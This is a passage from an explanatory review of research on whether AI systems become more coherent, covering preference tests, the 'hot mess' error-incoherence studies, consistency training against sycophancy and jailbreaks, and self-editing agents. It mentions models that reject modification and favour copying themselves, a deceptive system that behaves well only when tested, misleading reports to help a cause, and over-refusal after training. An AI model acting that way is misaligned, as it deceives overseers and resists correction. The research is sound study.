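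In another test, users asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. Several models more often picked the activity that, in a separate conversation, they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues note that many of the effects are small, and that they developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank models.

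In the giraffe question, the estimate determined where the money went, whereas in the writing competition, better work only improved the chance of winning by some unknown amount. The giraffe question also set a good cause against a bad one, while the competition mostly compared acceptable outcomes. The results suggest that broad moral values affect models' behaviour when an answer directly decides the outcome, but that finer rankings among acceptable outcomes may not.

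The giraffe result is ambiguous evidence about consistency. The number of spots does not depend on anyone's bet, so if the bet changes what the model believes, its beliefs are inconsistent. If the model instead believes one figure and reports another to help the good cause, it could be consistent but misleading its user.

### Does any study isolate size?

None of these studies separates size from the other differences between models. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from many developers by exam score. Wasson and colleagues tested only one model from each developer. In the writing study, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had a held-out accuracy of 93.6%, close to the average for all seven models, so this measure may no longer distinguish small models from large ones. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that distillation makes claims about size hard to test. They conjecture that it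 may make a small model more consistent than the larger model it learned from, which would fit GPT-5.4 Mini's lead.

The Llama and Qwen pairs come closest to isolating the effect of size, since each pair belongs to one family. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the models answered questions only about investments. A controlled test would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same post-training, and measure each model's consistency before and after post-training.

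Results from GLM-4.5 suggest that post-training might have a large effect. The base model passed 10.1% of the ladder sequences, and the post-trained version without reasoning passed 79.5%, a far bigger gap than any between model sizes. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which can reveal tiny dips that a count of twenty answers would miss. Buchanan and Foster provide more direct evidence that developers can shape preferences. They trained the smaller Llama model toward two chosen attitudes to risk, and its later choices closely matched both.

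If training makes models more consistent, that supports the view that makers and training processes remove contradictions, which Grace, Bales and Yudkowsky all allow for. It is weak evidence about whether a model would remove its own contradictions. The models in these tests had little chance to try, because researchers generally asked each question separately. A model could not see that its answers to three questions formed a cycle, so it could not meet Grace's first condition, detecting the inconsistency.

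## Does longer reasoning make AI systems more consistent?

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to catch its mistakes, so we might expect it to be more consistent. But *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) suggests that agents in general tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are. People are the most intelligent creatures we know of, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other goal, and what they do varies with chance and small details of the prompt.

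### Ranking animals, people, companies and machines

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, who all had a PhD or were working toward one. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the coherence raters how well each entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell any of the raters his hypothesis.

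Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein, who called the experiment a pilot, warned that they may have understood the question differently.

The survey measured opinions about coherence, and one commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that people call a thing coherent when a simple description fits it. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it needs water, but it seems more coherent than a rat because there is less behaviour to explain. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar possibility, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but people understand fewer of a crow's actions. The same commenter suspected a selection effect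 among the organisations. If organisations become well known by being either clever or single-minded, a list of well-known ones will include few that are neither, and the two qualities will look opposed even if they are unrelated.

Other critics argued that incoherent agents can still be dangerous. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that bind the whole country. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) adds that Congress, given the power to achieve almost anything, would still pursue useful intermediate goals such as gaining resources. Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this too, treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 40% of it coherently is five times as effective as one with a capability of 10 that applies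 80%.

Sohl-Dickstein also thought that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, which is close to Omohundro's prediction. He said it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

### Measuring the share of error that varies

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic and worked with a team that replaced the ratings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

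error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. An answer's error is its squared distance from the correct answer, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. A model that answers A six times in ten, B twice and C twice has an average error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), so its bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. The other 0.56 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.56 / 0.8 = 70%.

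| Answers in repeated runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Any of the four, at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest error incoherence because its few mistakes are all on questions it usually answers correctly.

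For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure that compares the logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same patterns when they squared differences instead. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that responses could reflect uncertainty without a change of answer.

The experiments, which the team ran in summer 2025, covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks were:

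- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, the exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to order their models.
- SWE-bench, where a model repairs reported faults in real software and automatic tests check its work.
- Questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In one version the model answered freely, so there was no right answer to measure bias against. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured only the scatter.

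### What longer reasoning does

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average. The share of error that came from variance grew with the length of reasoning, and on SWE-bench it also grew with the number of actions. The pattern held for all the main models, with a few exceptions among the free-form answers about safety.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. The team controlled for this by splitting the runs on each GPQA question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions also had higher error incoherence.

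This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. Critics pointed out that on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support more. Suppose A is correct, and short runs give A 60% of the time and B 40%, while long runs give A 60%, B 20% and C 20%. Accuracy would stay the same, but error incoherence would rise from 60% to 70%. The increase would come from the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason for longer on runs where it is already switching between answers.

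A better test of what reasoning does is to change how much of it a model is allowed, using the reasoning budget setting in the companies' software. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs, and in the opposite direction. Because the companies don't publish how the budgets work, Hägele and colleagues could only suggest that a larger budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. They found no clear relation on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use was associated with higher error incoherence.

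A run that happens to be long is a sign of inconsistent errors, but giving a model more room to reason doesn't seem to cause them and may help a little. The second result agrees with the preference tests in which most models became more consistent when reasoning was switched on.

Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For the model with 70% error incoherence in the table, averaging four answers would cut variance from 0.56 to 0.14 and error incoherence to 37%, but would take four times the computation. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

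### What model size does

The results for size point in different directions:

| Setting | Error incoherence as models grow |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU and GPQA questions | Stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |
| Gemma 3, MMLU | Falls in four of five difficulty groups, rises slightly in the hardest |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
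| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On hard questions, bias fell with size about as fast as on easy ones, but variance fell much more slowly. For example, if a model has a bias² and a variance of 0.4 each, and a larger model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.32, total error falls from 0.8 to 0.52 while error incoherence rises from 50% to 62%. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

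The optimiser experiment was a more controlled test. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps toward the lowest point of a curved surface in four dimensions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step in about 20,000 recorded runs of the program. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, then each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on their own predictions. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

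The variance in this experiment isn't quite the same kind as in the others. A network always took the same step from the same point, so the scatter must come from different starting points, not from repeated runs of the same task.

### The dispute over the conclusions

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", and concludes that advanced AI systems will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't fit the pursuit of any stable goal. An accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. Soon after publication, the forum user RobertM objected to these claims in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026).

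RobertM mainly objects that the word "incoherence" is misleading. In ordinary English it suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour, but a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent while making hardly any errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Replying to the post, Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect model would still be good news, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from run to run. This is less reassuring if one wrong choice can do lasting harm.

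The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference uses the term "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". One member of the team agreed in the forum discussion that "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

RobertM also argued that the paper reports its results on size selectively, since error incoherence fell or stayed level in most of those experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He counted three settings and said that intelligence and incoherence rise together in two of them, the optimiser and his 2023 survey. That count gives a lot of weight to the opinions of 11 raters. His more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, fits the data better, and the team's revised blog post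 describes the relationship as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the original post, calling parts of it sloppy. RobertM accepted that the paper could fairly have reported a link between error incoherence and task length.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree most about what the small networks can reveal about future systems. RobertM pointed out that a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it has a different goal. Its bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a powerful AI would pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he didn't understand the distinction. He trusts the experiment more than thought experiments, because regularities found in toy systems have often held for much larger ones. But his reply doesn't answer the objection, because even if the trend held at every size, the bias in this experiment would still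 measure how well a network imitates a program with the right goal.

RobertM added that the paper leaves out deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want, so its errors would show up as bias. That is true only if the tests catch those errors. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested could have high error incoherence, because the only errors measured would be a few unintended mistakes.

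Hägele and colleagues give another reason for caution. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had little bias of the second kind, since a right answer or a passing test is close to what people want. Where developers specify the objective badly, the team expects consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable.

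The two sides also disagreed about whether training is likely to produce a coherent optimiser. Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and note that systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all such systems. RobertM quoted Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small part, and training produces those because it is aimed at them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since almost every useful property takes hard work to train. He argued that developers work hard to reduce overall error but don't try to change the mix of bias and variance. The region of rational designs in Omohundro's image could also be tiny. The important question is whether the steps lead toward that region, and its size doesn't determine the answer.

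### Random errors and inconsistent preferences

Error incoherence is a different property from inconsistency among preferences, and an agent can have either without the other. Suppose the taxi agent's makers want it to stay in Berkeley and keep its money. Four versions of the agent might behave as follows:

| What the agent does | Its preferences | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Goes once round the loop on every run | Cyclic | 0% |
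| Goes once round the loop on half of its runs | Cyclic | 50% |
| Ranks San Jose first and goes there on every run | Consistent | 0% |
| Ranks Berkeley first but boards the San Jose taxi by mistake on one run in ten | Consistent | 90% |

Repairing an agent's preferences could even raise its error incoherence. If the agent in the first row removed its cycle by ranking Berkeley first, and then made only the occasional mistake shown in the last row, its error incoherence would go from 0% to 90%, even though it would have stopped paying $150 for nothing on every run. So a rise in error incoherence is not evidence against Omohundro's prediction, nor would a fall be evidence for it.

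The measure also depends on a target that someone else chose. The agent that goes to San Jose made no mistake by its own preferences, and all of its error comes from the difference between its goal and its makers' goal. Preference tests need no such target because they compare an agent's choices with one another.

A closer measure would compare the choices that a model makes within a single run. The team member who proposed the narrower label listed this as a separate kind of coherence that the team had not studied. *From drift to hot mess failures* (2026), a follow-up post, also separates the meanings of "coherence", but the evaluation it proposes would measure how much a system's results vary between runs on long tasks. The post reports no new results about alignment. Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems that work on much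 longer tasks.

Even so, the experiments reveal a difficulty for an agent that wants to repair its own preferences. Finding a cycle and choosing which preference to give up could take many steps, and Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. If an agent's conclusions vary from run to run, it might adopt a different ranking depending on when it did the work, and then protect whichever one it adopted. It could do the search several times and compare the results before changing anything, which is an advantage over averaging actions in the world, but each extra search adds to the computation the repair requires.

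## Do AI systems correct their own inconsistencies when they can?

An agent's answers can become more consistent even if it never uses its ability to search for its own contradictions. Developers can train a model to give matching answers, or a separate program can correct its answers afterward. Omohundro's argument predicts that a system will notice its own contradictions and remove them because doing so serves its goals. Success at training or outside correction is not evidence of such a drive, but it does show what else changes when a system's answers become more consistent.

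### Training by developers

Language models often answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer if the user favours it, which researchers call sycophancy. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as inconsistencies, because the model responds to the same request in different ways.

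Their simpler method records the model's answer to a plain question such as "What is 2 + 2?" They then add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to give its recorded answer to the longer prompt as well. A second method works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. It trains the model to process the part that both prompts share in the same way each time. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and its score on the MMLU exam when nobody suggested anything:

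| Model | Avoided the suggestion, before | After training on answers | After training on activations | Exam score, before | Exam score after training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
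| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Training on answers also cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. But the model became too cautious. It answered 73% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 98%.

The method needs no list of correct answers, but people still decide which of two conflicting responses the model keeps. Irpan and colleagues always kept the response to the plain prompt, and for jailbreaks they used only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. They warn that without this filter, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

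In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model label a set of examples, for instance as true or false, and then train it on its own labels. Their algorithm looks for labels that score well on mutual predictability, which measures how confidently the model could guess each label from all the others. The labels should also be logically consistent, which rules out, for example, marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

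One of their illustrations uses four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on the tests that check a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Only four of the sixteen ways to label these claims are logically consistent, because exactly one of the first two claims must be true, and exactly one of the last two. Of these four, mutual predictability favours the two that treat honesty and correct code alike, and the model assigns a higher probability to the one in which both are harmless. So the model's earlier training determines which of the logically consistent repairs it makes.

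Finding the best set of labels would take too much computation for realistic amounts of data, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and resolves contradictions as they appear. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model trained on the resulting labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the correct labels. An earlier method that relied on logical consistency alone reached 63%.

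*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that favoring consistent answers improves accuracy by drawing out knowledge the pretrained model already has. Answers to which the model assigns high joint probability have a short description relative to what it has learned, and preferring them guards against overfitting.

To show this limit, Wen and colleagues supposed that someone likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. In another task, people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels never contradicted one another but were only 60% accurate, while the algorithm was about 80% accurate.

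Training can also raise consistency and lower accuracy. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared them in pairs as its own judge, and received a higher reward for the arguments it preferred. They then tested it on other material:

| Test | Before | After |
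|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Reaches no stable verdict when it judges two arguments | 33.5% | 47.3% |

Training halved one kind of contradiction in the model's verdicts but left another. The model still sides with whoever tells the story, so it agrees with both parties to a quarrel. It also became less consistent as a judge of arguments. Learning to give the same verdict in both orders apparently did not give it a general disposition to avoid contradicting itself. Training wasn't necessary for the gain, since four worked examples in the prompt cut the original model's reversals to 2.1%.

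### Correction by an outside program

A program that checks a model's answers can also revise them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built one for models that predict events such as elections. They use the Dutch book to measure the size of a contradiction, not just to detect one. The measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradiction.

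Suppose the model must let a trader change its probabilities. A trader who moves a statement's probability from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) dollars if the statement is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where negative amounts are losses. Suppose the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to the event not happening. The trader's best move is to change these to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.65 cents on the first change and gains 11.66 cents on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 cents on the second. The trader gains about one cent either way.

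For a probability p that something happens and q that it does not, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 × log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The earlier agent, 51% confident of both a statement and its negation, scores 0.04 cents. A model that gives 89% and 1% scores 5.7 cents, more than one that gives 50% and 60%, although both sums are ten points from 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a score of one cent or more as a failed check. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks that compared its probabilities for an event and its negation.

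Among the models tested, those that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better. For checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was as high as 0.92. Results on other checks predicted little about forecasting error, and on questions drawn from news articles the correlation for the negation check was −0.36. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that correcting a model's inconsistencies would improve its forecasts.

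To test repair directly, Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that wraps around a forecaster. It generates a question logically related to the original, asks the model both, works out the trader's best prices, and reports the new price for the original question as the forecast. In the example, it would answer 45% instead of 50%. They applied it to GPT-4o mini, sometimes with up to four rounds of repair. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

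A likely reason is that the repair picks a value between two estimates without checking which has better support. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. The repaired chance of winning is about 79%, whether the first estimate came from good polls or from a misreading of the question. A forecaster can also pass the checks on negation and paraphrase by answering 50% to every question.

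One round of repair may not remove the inconsistency it targets. If the model assigns a probability of 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the program will report about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, which are still about 10 points apart.

Similar programs exist for text. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure that prompts a model to write pairs of sentences about the same thing. A second role, the analyser, detects contradictions and rewrites the sentences to remove them. An agent could run such a tool on its own text, but someone or something would have to give it a reason to.

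### Models whose answers come under challenge

The most direct test of self-repair would be to show a model its own contradictory answers and record whether it revises them, which answer it gives up, and whether the change lasts. A limited search found no published experiment that does this, though several come close.

*Certainty robustness* (2026) describes what three models did when a user responded to their answers with "You are wrong!" The last figure for GPT-5.2 follows from the others:

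| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 93 | 11 |

All three corrected the same number of mistakes but differed in how many correct answers they gave up, so a system's readiness to revise its answers is a poor sign of its ability to correct itself.

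A real contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a user's objection alone carries no information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes a design to separate these cases. After the model's first answer, the user either expresses doubt or supplies relevant evidence, and the researchers measure how the answer changes in each case. According to the paper's title, training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at learning from evidence.

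A test of self-repair would need a similar comparison. Researchers could show a model three of its preferences that form a cycle, and three others that they falsely say form a cycle. If it revised equally often in both cases, it would be deferring to the researcher, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects may have done when they changed their choices to fit absurd rules.

A change of attitude after an action is a closer parallel to self-repair. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who write an essay against their own view often shift toward the essay's position, especially if they feel they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports a similar shift in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then was told to ignore the essay and give its "true attitude" toward him. In some conditions the prompt said it could choose which essay to write,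 but added that one kind would be more useful. The shift depended on whether the model was offered this choice.

If this counts as a repair, its direction is strange, because the model changes its attitude to fit the essay. Being offered a choice also gives the model no information about Putin. The new attitude would normally disappear when the next conversation begins.

A model that reasons before it responds may catch its own contradictions within a single answer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which language models often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but did so much less when they reasoned more. The models may have noticed and removed contradictions, or they may have just understood each question better.

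### Agents that edit themselves

Omohundro had no example of a system that rewrote itself, but many now exist. The idea behind them goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. It therefore starts with a utility function, so it has no preference cycle to repair.

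Useful proofs of this kind are very hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. Its coding agents modify their own code, and the system archives promising versions as starting points for later agents. The paper defines self-improvement as a coding task, so an agent succeeds by becoming a better programmer. The agents can't edit the rules for maintaining the archive or selecting parents.

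*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes related systems with similar aims. Live-SWE-agent builds its own tools while it repairs software. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent and its descendants perform. Such rewards could remove an inconsistency that lowers a test score, but they give no incentive to remove one that doesn't.

Some experiments let systems edit their instructions or stated values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs with six models. Whether a model stopped modifying itself depended mainly on which model it was, and much less on its assigned goal. In most of each model's runs, the stated values included honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values appeared in the first version the model saved and remained even after more than 100 modifications.

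This stability may not be a sign of an agent guarding its goals. GPT-4o kept the same words through more than 100 rounds in which a blind judge could not tell its new versions from the old ones, which suggests that most of its changes did nothing. The study also covered only stated values and did not test whether the models acted on them.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave coding agents different values. Agents told to value openness did best on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of difficult optimisation problems, and agents told to value conservation did worst. When the agents could rewrite their values in every round, the gap between the best and worst results shrank roughly threefold, as conservation agents improved and openness agents got worse. Trying to perform better would explain only the improvement, and trying to protect their goals would explain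 neither change. The agents may not have treated the assigned values as their own, and may have drifted back toward the model's usual behaviour.

Editing one part of an agent may leave the rest unchanged. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini that replaced a self-description stressing caution with one stressing quick decisions, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original description. The agent kept acting decisively, contrary to the restored description. Similarly, an agent that rewrote its stated preferences to make them consistent but kept its old memories could behave in ways that contradict the new preferences.

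*MicroVerse* (2026) records how simulated characters revise their own profiles, and warns that a model's self-description, behaviour and underlying preferences may not match. In its pilot, 27 of the 111 moral boundaries that characters added to their profiles concerned self-deception. These additions express a concern with being honest with oneself, but they don't show that the characters followed the rules they wrote.

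Training can also change a model's attitude to being modified. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on different descriptions of what they are, none of which mentioned goals. In hypothetical choices, where no model could actually edit anything, some of these models rejected modifications to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the original models did. If the result carries over to real choices, how developers describe an agent may affect its willingness to accept repairs.

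There appears to be no published experiment that measures the consistency of a system's preferences before and after the system edits itself. Existing studies of self-editing agents therefore show that current systems will modify themselves when researchers direct them to, but not that they remove contradictions among their preferences when they edit themselves.

### A predictor with nothing to repair

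A model trained only to predict text might have no reason to make itself more coherent. The forum post *One path to coherence* considers an ideal predictor, which only narrows its predictions to fit the input. It has no preferences about the state of the world, including about money, so if the input is a story about the taxi agent, it will predict another $50 ride regardless of the cost. It is already coherent by the axioms, with a utility function that covers only its own outputs, given its inputs.

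The post suggests that an agent with a preference cycle could become coherent in the same way. The taxi agent would turn each preference into a rule, such as "in Berkeley, go to San Francisco", and value following the rules. It would take the same rides and lose the same money, but it would no longer be inconsistent, because it would now want the rides themselves. The post calls this conditionalization. In effect, it turns Shah's construction, which gives any behaviour a utility function, into a repair that an agent could adopt.

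People would find it hard to turn a cycle in their preferences into a set of rules. Their many preferences about the world are connected, so doing this with one cycle could force them to do the same with others in ways they would reject. But nearly all of a predictor's dispositions are already rules about what to output. Preferences about the world would conflict with those rules, so the simplest way for a predictor to become more coherent is to have fewer such preferences. The post therefore argues that a slightly imperfect predictor is unlikely to turn itself into an agent that pursues goals.

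No experiment supports the argument, and the post doesn't claim that ordinary training produces the ideal. Developers also train deployed models further with rewards, and sparse rewards constrain a model's values less tightly than prediction does. The fairly consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found could reflect preferences about the world, but they could also come from a predictor imitating a character with such preferences, and a questionnaire can't distinguish the two.

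Coherence of this kind also doesn't guarantee consistent answers, as the post notes. An ideal predictor of human text would reproduce people's contradictions, so it could fail every preference test and still have nothing to correct by its own standard.

Competition could still favour other repairs, because an agent that turns its cyclic preferences into rules keeps losing money. The post adds that a predictor could stay indifferent to the world while a surrounding program selects among ways of using it, and that the combined system would then be an agent with its own tendencies. The Darwin Gödel Machine has roughly this structure, with language models at its core and an archive that selects among the agents built on them. Such a system would gain any consistency about the world from the tests that determine which agents have descendants.
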